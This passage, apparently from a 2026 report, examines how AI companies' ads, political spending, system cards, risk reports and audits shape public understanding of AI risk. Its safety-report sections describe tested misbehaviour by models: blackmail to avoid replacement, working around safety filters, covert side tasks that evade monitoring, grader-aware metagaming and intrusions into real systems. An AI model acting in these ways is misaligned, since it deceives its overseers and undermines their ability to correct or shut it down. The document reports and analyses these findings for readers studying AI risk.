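| Chatbot or video on college fees | Just under 60% after five weeks |
| The invented example | 50% after one week, 3% after five |

The assumption that half of an ad's effect fades each week therefore falls somewhere in the middle after one week, but the effect probably doesn't fade at a constant rate. *How Quickly We Forget*, a study of advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in state and congressional races in 2006, found that most of the effect disappears quickly but some lasts at least six weeks.

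In the climate experiment, three messages were no more persuasive than one, but their effect lasted longer. That advantage was gone after eight weeks, when 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. If AI ads work the same way, a company that keeps airing its film will maintain its 2-point effect but not increase it to 4 or 6.

Maintaining the effect of ads can get expensive. The heaviest schedule of television ads in Texas cost about $3 million a week at the time. J-PAL calculates that this was less than $5 for each voter moved, but little of the effect remained a week or two later. A political campaign can deal with this by buying its ads just before the election. Nobody knows when the public will need to understand loss of control over AI, so AI developers can't time their ads this way.

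Ads about issues may have different effects from ads about candidates. Kalla and Broockman, whose work Khan summarises in *Interest Groups and TV Ads*, found that television ads by organised groups can change opinions and inform viewers, but that the results depend on the ad and how long it runs. The ads had no effect on whether people would take political action for immigrants' rights. Kalla and Broockman suggest that groups seeking lasting change might do better with personal conversations.

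### "There's hope in hard questions"

In July 2026 Anthropic released a 90-second film called *There's Hope in Hard Questions*. STALKR, a firm that researched images for it, reports in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) that the film ran extensively during the football World Cup. The film shows still photographs while members of the public ask questions. The images include a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, according to the *Fortune* article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026). One voice asks, "Can AI be trusted?" Others ask who will hit the brakes if someone needs to, and what work will mean if AI takes almost all the jobs.

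The questions become hopeful about halfway through, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*. Some of the later ones are about what AI might do for health.

Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement that came with the film, explains that the company wanted to understand the public's hopes and concerns. Anthropic had asked 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users about these and held dozens of focus groups. The announcement invites people to send in their hardest questions and promises that Anthropic will report publicly what it does about them and where it falls short of its goals.

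The film is an odd fit for the definition of developer-led public education, because it raises the subject of danger more openly than any airline or power company would, but viewers learn no facts from it. It doesn't explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, or how likely experts think that is. Most of the concerns in the announcement are about jobs, creative work and human relationships. A line about AI's capabilities falling into "the wrong hands" comes closest to describing catastrophic misuse, and loss of control comes up mainly in the question about the brakes. If the film changed anything, it was more likely to be how much attention people pay to AI risk, or their opinion of Anthropic, than their understanding of the risk.

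The invitation to send in questions is closer to the engagement model, but as with Meta's forums, the company doesn't have to act on what it hears.

### Praise, ridicule and the airline comparison

Reactions to the film were mixed. Sam Altman wrote that he "thought this was satire". TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* quotes YouTube commenters who called the film "dystopian marketing slop" and "pretty horrifying", and others who found it "profoundly beautiful". It also notes that Altman runs a rival company, so he is not a neutral reviewer.

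Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?*, a review in the advertising trade press, was favourable because Anthropic admitted that some questions had no answer yet. The review adds that humility is itself a way of selling. Volkswagen's "Think Small" campaign presented a tiny car's size as an advantage when Americans loved big cars. KFC apologised with a rude rearrangement of its initials when its British restaurants ran out of chicken. A viewer who knows how such ads work could take Anthropic's frankness for the same technique.

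Gioino makes the most developed case against the film. Airlines learned long ago to keep safety out of their marketing, because the word makes people think of crashes. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, advertising its security amid threats of hijackings and bombings. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert whom Gioino cites says the bombing persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

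She connects this with the linguist George Lakoff's observation that people who hear "don't think of an elephant" immediately think of one. On this view, engineers and corporate buyers took Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, while everyone else came to associate AI companies with danger.

The comparison holds on one point, which is that a company that advertises its safety takes a risk it can't control, because a single accident turns the ad into evidence against the company. Slovic's work on trust predicts the same thing. Anthropic would face this problem if one of its models were involved in a serious incident.

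But the history doesn't show that talk of safety drove passengers away. In the Pan Am case, a bomb discredited a promise, and the 1930s rules show only what advertisers believed. Airlines also have a different aim. They want passengers to forget about crashes, which passengers can safely do because regulators inspect the planes regardless, whereas a company that wants the public to take the dangers of AI seriously wants people to think about those dangers. If the film made viewers uneasy about the whole industry, Gioino would consider that a failure, but someone who believes the industry is dangerous might see the film as the most honest thing an AI company has broadcast.

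Her evidence that the film had this effect is also thin. She cites polls by Gallup, Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University that show a sceptical public, but most of that scepticism predates the film. Pew has tracked a rise in concern since 2021, and its June 2026 figures already showed that rise a month before the film's release.

### Nobody has published a test

Neither Anthropic nor any pollster seems to have published a randomised test of how the film, or any other AI company's ads, affected viewers' beliefs about risk. The available evidence is market research. iSpot, a firm that tests commercials, asked Americans aged 16 to 49 about an earlier Anthropic ad called "Problems", and its look stood out to them most. These ratings don't measure beliefs about AI.

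After Anthropic's Super Bowl ad, the social media analysts at Pulsar tracked posts about Claude and ChatGPT. Pulsar's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that positive sentiment about Claude on the theme of trust rose 122%. That percentage means little without the starting figure, which could be tiny. People who post about chatbots are not a representative sample of the public, and Pulsar attributes part of the change to a major ChatGPT outage at about the same time. The ad was about commercials in chatbots, so even a real gain in trust might not extend to what Anthropic says about catastrophic risks from AI.

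The closest thing to a published message test on AI is Blue Rose Research's test of how well messages about AI move voters toward Democrats. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the firm used leading questions and a false claim about how many jobs AI would destroy, and says "they are optimizing disinformation". This is a fair criticism of the messages, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong, because an experiment can accurately measure how well a false claim persuades people.

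Companies may well have run such tests and kept the results private. Hewitt and colleagues note that the vast majority of political campaigns' experiments stay private, and AI companies have the same reasons for secrecy. Publishable tests would not be hard to run. Meta already provides tools for withholding ads from a random group of users and surveying both groups, and a television campaign can start at different times in different cities, as Perry's did in Texas. If Anthropic showed its film everywhere at once, however, it has no comparison group and cannot create one with a later survey.

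Anthropic could still run a survey experiment in which one group watches the film and another watches an unrelated commercial, then ask both about catastrophic misuse, loss of control, safety testing and Anthropic's honesty. It would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect an effect of one percentage point. That is a large sample, though the company had just surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears.

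### Election money that rarely mentions AI

The industry's largest advertising budgets are political. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money for election spending as long as it acts independently of candidates. It opposes rules that it thinks would hold back AI innovation. Koltai (2026) reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation by the research group Bellingcat, that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's founders.

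Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants safety rules for AI, is on the other side. It has received $40 million from Anthropic and funds its own super PACs. So Anthropic and a leading figure at another AI developer were funding opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections.

Koltai does not list OpenAI itself among the donors to Leading the Future, so the group falls outside a strict definition of developer-led public education. Public First Action meets that definition, at least in its funding. Most voters probably wouldn't distinguish between the two groups this way, and many would have no reason to, because the ads often don't mention AI.

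Both networks run separate groups for each party's voters. Of the roughly $52 million that Leading the Future had paid out by the start of November, $20 million went to a group that targets Democrats and $20 million to one that targets Republicans. Its money paid for an ad in Utah that praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and one in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Ads funded with Anthropic's money followed the same pattern.

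This spending does nothing to educate the public. It might still change policy by changing who sits in Congress, which seems to be its purpose. It also carries a risk that the nuclear industry's leaked documents illustrate. A voter who discovers that an AI company's money paid for an ad about something else learns that the company tries to influence people without telling them what it wants. In a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people by Blue Rose Research, 64% agreed that things in America are rigged for the elite and that big corporations play by their own rules. The discovery would confirm what those people already thought.

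### Build American AI and data centers

One group in the Leading the Future network, Build American AI, does advertise about AI. It is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), a critical newsletter article, cites an NBC News report that the group has said it has $50 million in cash reserves. At the rate Perry's campaign paid in Texas, that would buy about 16 weeks of the heaviest television advertising in one large state.

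Some of the group's ads say that America must lead the AI race, and others attack Wall Street and promise a more inclusive economy. Many ask people to sign a letter to Congress for a national AI plan. One warns that innovation stops when every state has its own rules.

In late summer the group concentrated on Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, where opposition to data centers (buildings full of computers that run AI) was growing fast. Bloomberg put the campaign's cost in the millions of dollars, according to *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026). The group promised good jobs and said in one post that data centers "are not evil". Ecarma replies that most of the jobs are temporary construction work and that even large sites need fewer than 200 permanent employees. The group has also blamed foreign adversaries, especially China, for stirring up opposition.

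Opposition to data centers had already reached a record before the campaign got going. Wilkins reports that in an August poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since March. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

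These results don't establish whether the ads worked, because there was no controlled test. The group advertised where opposition was growing fastest, so places with ads would look worse than places without them even if the ads worked. The votes were local, and the totals don't separate towns that saw many of the ads from towns that saw none. Without the ads, the industry might have lost by more. The results show only that tens of millions of dollars did not come close to reversing the opposition. The vaccine and election experiments would lead one to expect roughly that, since an effect of a point or two can't close a 20-point gap.

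Data centers are also a different issue from advanced AI risk. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a person can share all of those complaints while thinking that extinction by AI is science fiction. Someone else might fear losing control of AI and still welcome a data center for the taxes it pays. The two issues could become connected if campaigners began to present a vote against a data center as a vote to slow down AI. For now, the votes show what people want built near their homes, and a company would be wrong to treat them as a verdict on its safety warnings.

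## What published safety reports do to public understanding

Anthropic's film raised questions about the dangers of AI but explained none of them. The company relies on system cards and risk reports for explanations, and OpenAI publishes similar documents. They are unusual because a company describes in detail how its own product misbehaved. Few people outside the field read them, so most of their effect on public opinion has to come through journalists.

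### What the reports contain

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The card reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, hacking, refusal of harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment, the model's welfare, and general ability.

Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Staff caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored from use inside the company. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected,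 which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

The chapter on alignment is 49 pages long and the one on general ability is 40. The ability chapter consists largely of benchmark scores, and the new model beats the old one on most of them, so the card also serves as sales material.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later as a web page, which the company keeps revising. On 9 September, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Some of the card's vocabulary is hard to understand, such as "verbalized metagaming", which means that a model reasons in its working notes about how someone will grade it. OpenAI's short companion for other readers, *Safety overview* (2026), numbers the most important points. The first, which is easy to follow, is that with the right tools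 and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A risk report covers a company's models together, including some that it hasn't released. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). While a system card mainly presents test results, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Readers who reject a claim can see which part of the conclusion depends on it. Anthropic also lists ways it could be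 wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

Reading both the September card and the August report would take about eleven hours, if we guess 400 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute. Anthropic writes them partly for the public and partly to satisfy regulators under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI rules.

### How much the companies disclose

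The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 large AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. They averaged 41 points, though a summary by Stanford's news office, *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), gives 40. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Compared with 2024, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

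The average fell by 17 points in a year, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The drop in company participation is better evidence of a decline. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own transparency, but only 30% did in 2025.

The index covers more than safety, including training data and how people use the models, so a long system card doesn't guarantee a high score. Google and OpenAI scored zero in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size. xAI and Midjourney, at the bottom of the ranking, shared no information about the risks of their models or what they were doing to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

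### Specialists read first

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that followed the new system card almost section by section. He agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk was still low, but objected to its judgment that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

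People who read only Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), would have come away with quite a different picture. It opens with electronic devices that the model designed, two problems it solved in the physics of black holes, and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it covers safety after performance and science.

Specialists sometimes get results without the public hearing about the issue. In June, Willison (2026) reported in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Jonathon Ready had noticed, in a 319-page system card, that Anthropic had limited how well Claude would help people building rival AI models. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that hands such requests to another of its models. Criticism may have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

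### The blackmail test

The best-known finding from any system card appeared in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and could read the company's emails, which implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

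Anthropic also explained that it had built the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". TechCrunch's was similar. Both articles explained further down that the model had only two options, and in full they gave roughly the same account as Anthropic. But someone who saw only the headline would have learned the result without the set-up, and might well have thought that switching off a chatbot is dangerous.

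The 84% is a conditional probability:

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail, given such a situation)

The test measured only the last term. If one working session in a million put the model in a comparable situation, the overall rate would be 0.84 in a million. The one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The headline was still useful even though it left out the set-up. Someone who expects companies to give AI agents more access and more to lose has good reason to care about the last term, because the first term, the chance of such a situation, will grow.

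The headlines also linked the behaviour to one company, Anthropic, which got the bad publicity because it had run the test and published the result. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who published further tests of this kind in 2026, write that the earlier research had found the behaviour in models across the industry, always in experimental scenarios.

### Two reports from 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who use it, and put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". NDTV covered the report under the headline *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The headline drew on a finding from tests in which the model operated a computer. Anthropic had written that the model was at times "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon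 development". NDTV quoted that sentence in the article but left "in small ways" out of the headline.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Axios and most other outlets led with that change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change sounded more dramatic than the reason for it, which was that incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

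The Next Web considered another disclosure in the report more serious. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off both the filters and the logs on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested the models. Anthropic had not counted these platforms as a risk in its February report, and has since corrected that report's risk rating from very low to low.

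The Next Web's headline was selective too. Anthropic had used another Claude model to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, but they concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

| Document | What Anthropic wrote | How the press presented it |
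|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025 | The model often chose blackmail when its only other option was to accept replacement | BBC headline: an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | In tests, the model gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons | NDTV headline: the report flags cases of chemical weapon development |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | The risk of *catastrophic* harm from misalignment is low, not very low | SC Media summary: the rating rose for "smaller hazards" |

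The last row comes from SC Media's news brief *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The brief relied on a SiliconANGLE story that used the same phrase, and it repeated that story's mistake about what Anthropic meant. The coverage made the finding sound milder, even though headlines often make findings sound worse than they are.

Word choice in news coverage also affects how the public understands a disclosure. The Next Web reported the release of GPT-6 Astra under the headline *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks and admits it is better at hiding* (2026). OpenAI made the disclosure, but "admits" attributes it to the model and makes it sound like a confession.

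No published survey seems to have asked what people took away from any of these stories. The nearest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 quiz, in which fewer than half of American adults knew that AI can act to prevent its own shutdown, the main finding of the blackmail test. The quiz had no earlier round, so it can't show how many people learned this from the headlines. A useful survey would ask people who remember the story whether the blackmail happened in a test or at a real company, who discovered it, and whether they trust the AI's developer more or less because of it.

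### Why honest companies might force the rest to publish

Publishing bad news about a product may make sense even if it leads to bad headlines. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know more than their customers and can prove what they say. If customers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent, almost every seller ends up disclosing, which economists call unravelling.

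Suppose three AI companies have models that deserve safety ratings of 90, 50 and 10 out of 100. Each company knows its own rating and can publish proof of it at no cost. The public knows the three ratings but not which company has which, and gives each company that hasn't published the average rating of that group.

| Who has published | Rating the public gives A (really 90) | B (really 50) | C (really 10) |
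|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 90 | 50 | 10 |

A publishes its rating because 90 is better than 50. The average rating of the silent firms is now lower, so B publishes its rating of 30 as well. C is then the only silent firm, and everyone can work out that its rating is 10. This happens without a law requiring firms to publish.

The result depends on people noticing when a company doesn't publish. Suppose that only one person in ten notices, and the others give any silent company 50 because they assume it is about average. Suppose also that the bad headlines and staff time that come with publishing are as bad for a company as losing 5 points. Once A has published, B gets 48 by staying silent (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50) and 45 by publishing (50 − 5), so it stays silent. C also stays silent and gets 48 for a model that deserves 10. B would publish only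 if more than a quarter of the public noticed silence.

Real people seem closer to the second version. In a laboratory game that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin describe in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was good and often withheld it when it was bad. Many of the players on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough when they were told nothing.

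The result also depends on readers being able to check the ratings. If nobody can check them, B and C will both claim a 90. A sensible reader would then ignore all three reports and give every company a 50, so A would gain nothing by reporting honestly.

The simple model assumes that everyone knows the company has something to disclose, but this may not be true of an AI company. A company that never ran a blackmail test has no result to disclose, and outsiders can't tell whether it is silent for that reason or because it is hiding a bad result. Because the bad news comes from testing for bad behaviour, a company worried about headlines has a reason not to test.

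The evidence on companies fits these failures better than it fits unravelling. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk reporting by the world's largest companies, found that most publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that manages its risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them. Companies that do disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism. Most of the companies studied don't build advanced AI, but the Transparency Index provides similar evidence about those that do. Stanford HAI attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to incentives across the industry, whereas under unravelling a company's own priorities would hardly matter.

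One result does fit the theory. The four companies in the index that sell only to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on how they build their models. A corporate buyer with a legal department is more likely to notice a missing answer than someone choosing an app. Mowshowitz is also likely to notice omissions. After reading the August report, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his view of things had improved somewhat, provided the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

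### Does admitting faults earn trust?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI company gains or loses by publishing its safety findings. The closest is the "Doomsday" packet, whose readers lost some confidence in safety testing, but Anthropic's text was only one of three in it. Better evidence comes from research on vaccines and nuclear power.

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues describe experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague information about a vaccine, and others read open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about the drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated, but raised their trust in the health authorities and made conspiracy theories less appealing. Vague reassurance didn't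 make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust.

John Kerr and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared how readers in Britain responded to two kinds of text. The persuasive text argued for its subject in the usual way, while the balanced text set out risks as well as benefits and explained how good the evidence was. For COVID-19 vaccines, readers found the two about equally trustworthy and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. For nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but the persuasive text left them more supportive of nuclear power. In both experiments, people who were neutral or opposed beforehand trusted the balanced text more. On AI, that group would include much of the American public.

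So people can believe a company and still become less supportive of its product. Although this hurts subscription sales, it may be a success for a developer trying to teach people about advanced AI risk, since a reader who has learned how a model fails ought to be a little more wary of it.

I expect AI developers to gain less trust than the messengers in these experiments. Petersen and colleagues studied health authorities, which don't profit from the vaccine. An admission from a company that many people already see as marketing its dangers could strike them as more marketing. Disclosure can also backfire when it gives people a reason for doubt and nothing to check. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research that found labelling news headlines as AI-generated made readers think them less accurate, regardless of whether they were true or whether an AI had written them. For full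 articles, listing the sources behind the text reduced the damage. A developer could do something similar by publishing the test materials along with the result.

### Whether an auditor would be believed

Outside auditors address the problem of proof in the three-company example. Readers who doubt a company's motives might believe someone with nothing to gain.

In December 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to each set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This set a deadline for a promise they had made in a September accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the time the need to build public confidence that the technology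 works as intended.

The companies also agreed to announce a plan for technical controls by the same date. They agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments includes publishing the auditors' findings.

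Earlier outside reviews varied considerably in independence. In METR's February and March 2026 pilot, *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of AI agents going rogue inside their companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies supplied private information and had no power to approve or block the result. METR's later review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report was less independent. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions, and that they worked from the company's report alone.

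A reviewer can be most convincing when it disagrees with the company that gave it access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the argument, made in an earlier Anthropic report from February, that AI which automates research poses a very low catastrophic risk. It concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic's conclusion could still be true. But METR depends on companies for access and had something to lose by writing that, which should make its favourable findings more believable too.

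Few members of the public will see such a review. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and give little detail about their methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with editorial control over the text and an explanation of whether any redactions affect the conclusions. Such reports would help specialists, but everyone else would still depend on journalists to pick out findings, and it is easier to write a headline about an auditor doubting a company's safety claim than about one agreeing with it.

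Who hires the auditor also matters. Under the accord, companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors, so a suspicious public may decide that the auditors have a stake as well. There are some grounds for suspicion. In the three-company example, suppose C publishes a false report claiming 90, keeps that rating if nobody catches it, and falls to 0 if an auditor does. Lying gives C a higher expected rating than admitting to 10 unless auditors catch at least eight false reports in nine. Occasional checks would not deter lying without some further penalty, which a voluntary accord doesn't provide.

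Anthropic has two other checks on its reports, but neither is a full outside audit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can now demand one but had not done so when the August report came out. The company also had a Claude model review its draft, and published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Publishing this was candid, but a sceptical reader seems very unlikely to trust a company's own model to review its report.

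Outside review can make the reports more accurate even if it doesn't change whom the public believes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search had missed a fourth case, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to send to METR (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

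A survey experiment could test whether the public would believe an audited report more. Researchers could show people the same safety finding with no mention of an audit, with an auditor hired by the company, or with an auditor that could publish without the company's permission. They should run the experiment once with a reassuring finding and once with a worrying one. An auditor might make reassurance more believable without changing how much people believe warnings, since many people already think the companies' warnings are sincere.

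## Warnings from executives and experts, and the effect of real incidents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other scientists who didn't run AI companies. The scientists' signatures mattered because someone who suspects companies of warning for publicity has good reason to give the warning more weight when independent experts endorse it.

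### Who disagreed with the statement, and why

When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample the same question, along with their reasons, and 31.2% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments from those who disagreed into themes. The last column of the table multiplies each share by 31.2% to show how common the reason was in the whole sample.

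| Reason for disagreeing | Share of dissenters | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

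(Some people gave several reasons, and others may have held reasons they didn't write down.)

Only about 7% of the sample rejected the statement on the grounds that AI would not cause extinction. The most common objection was to the comparison with other threats. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change was more urgent. People who rejected the statement for this reason could still support rules for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but adds that people who reject them may be just as worried about AI as before.

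The people who said "not yet" often thought AI was too weak in 2023 to worry about. One had written a research paper in 1984 on the dangers of AI and had yet to see them. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. If these objections had rested only on what AI could do, they should have faded as the systems improved. That may have happened among liberals, whose concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. Concern among conservatives didn't rise, although they saw the same technology improve.

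The objections about control are easier to answer with facts. One person wrote that AI will do only what people have programmed it to do, and another didn't see why someone couldn't shut the computer off. In developers' own tests, models have schemed to avoid replacement, which is directly relevant to both beliefs.

These surveys measure agreement with the statement, not persuasion. They don't show how many people would have given the same answer before it existed, or how much the famous names influenced them.

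### Telling people that experts agree

A list of signatories tells readers that some experts are worried. A consensus message tells them how many experts agree, for example that 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how such a message could change support for a policy:

1. A person reads the figure and raises their estimate of how many experts agree.
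2. Thinking that more experts agree, the person believes the claim more strongly or worries about it more.
3. The stronger belief makes the person more willing to support action.

The effect on policy support is roughly the product of the effects at the three steps, so a large change at the first step can produce only a small change in support. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a message raises people's estimate of expert agreement by 20 points, each of those points raises belief by 0.2 points, and each point of belief raises support by 0.3 points. Support then rises by 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 points.

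Experiments support the first step best, perhaps because people only need to remember a number they have just read. The later steps are harder to establish because researchers can randomly choose who sees the message but not who believes it. People who accept the figure may already have trusted scientists, and they might have supported the policy anyway.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to tell others about it. These indirect effects can exist even if the messages didn't raise support overall, because the messages may also have put some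 people off in another way.

The message worked more through beliefs about AI among people who thought scientists were bad at working together, and more through hope among those who thought scientists were good at it.

Both experiments dealt with beneficial uses of AI, and the model probably wouldn't work as well for AI risk. The climate message is powerful because the 97% figure is true, and there is no comparable consensus among AI researchers about catastrophe. The typical researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at about 5%, and prominent people in the field disagree widely. A truthful communicator would have to say that experts disagree, or make a weaker claim that most of them accept. In Field's small survey of AI experts, more than three quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. "Most experts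 think this deserves concern" is therefore a defensible message, but it doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

An accurate message could also reduce concern. Someone who assumes that most AI researchers expect doom has reason to worry less after learning about the 5%, while someone who assumes that no serious scientist worries about it has reason to worry more. Under the model, the direction of the change depends on what people believed beforehand, so a developer that used it honestly couldn't choose whether concern rose or fell.

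The 2023 statement avoided this problem by listing only its signatories, so readers couldn't tell how many experts had declined to sign or had never seen it. A critic such as Yann LeCun can respond with another list of names.

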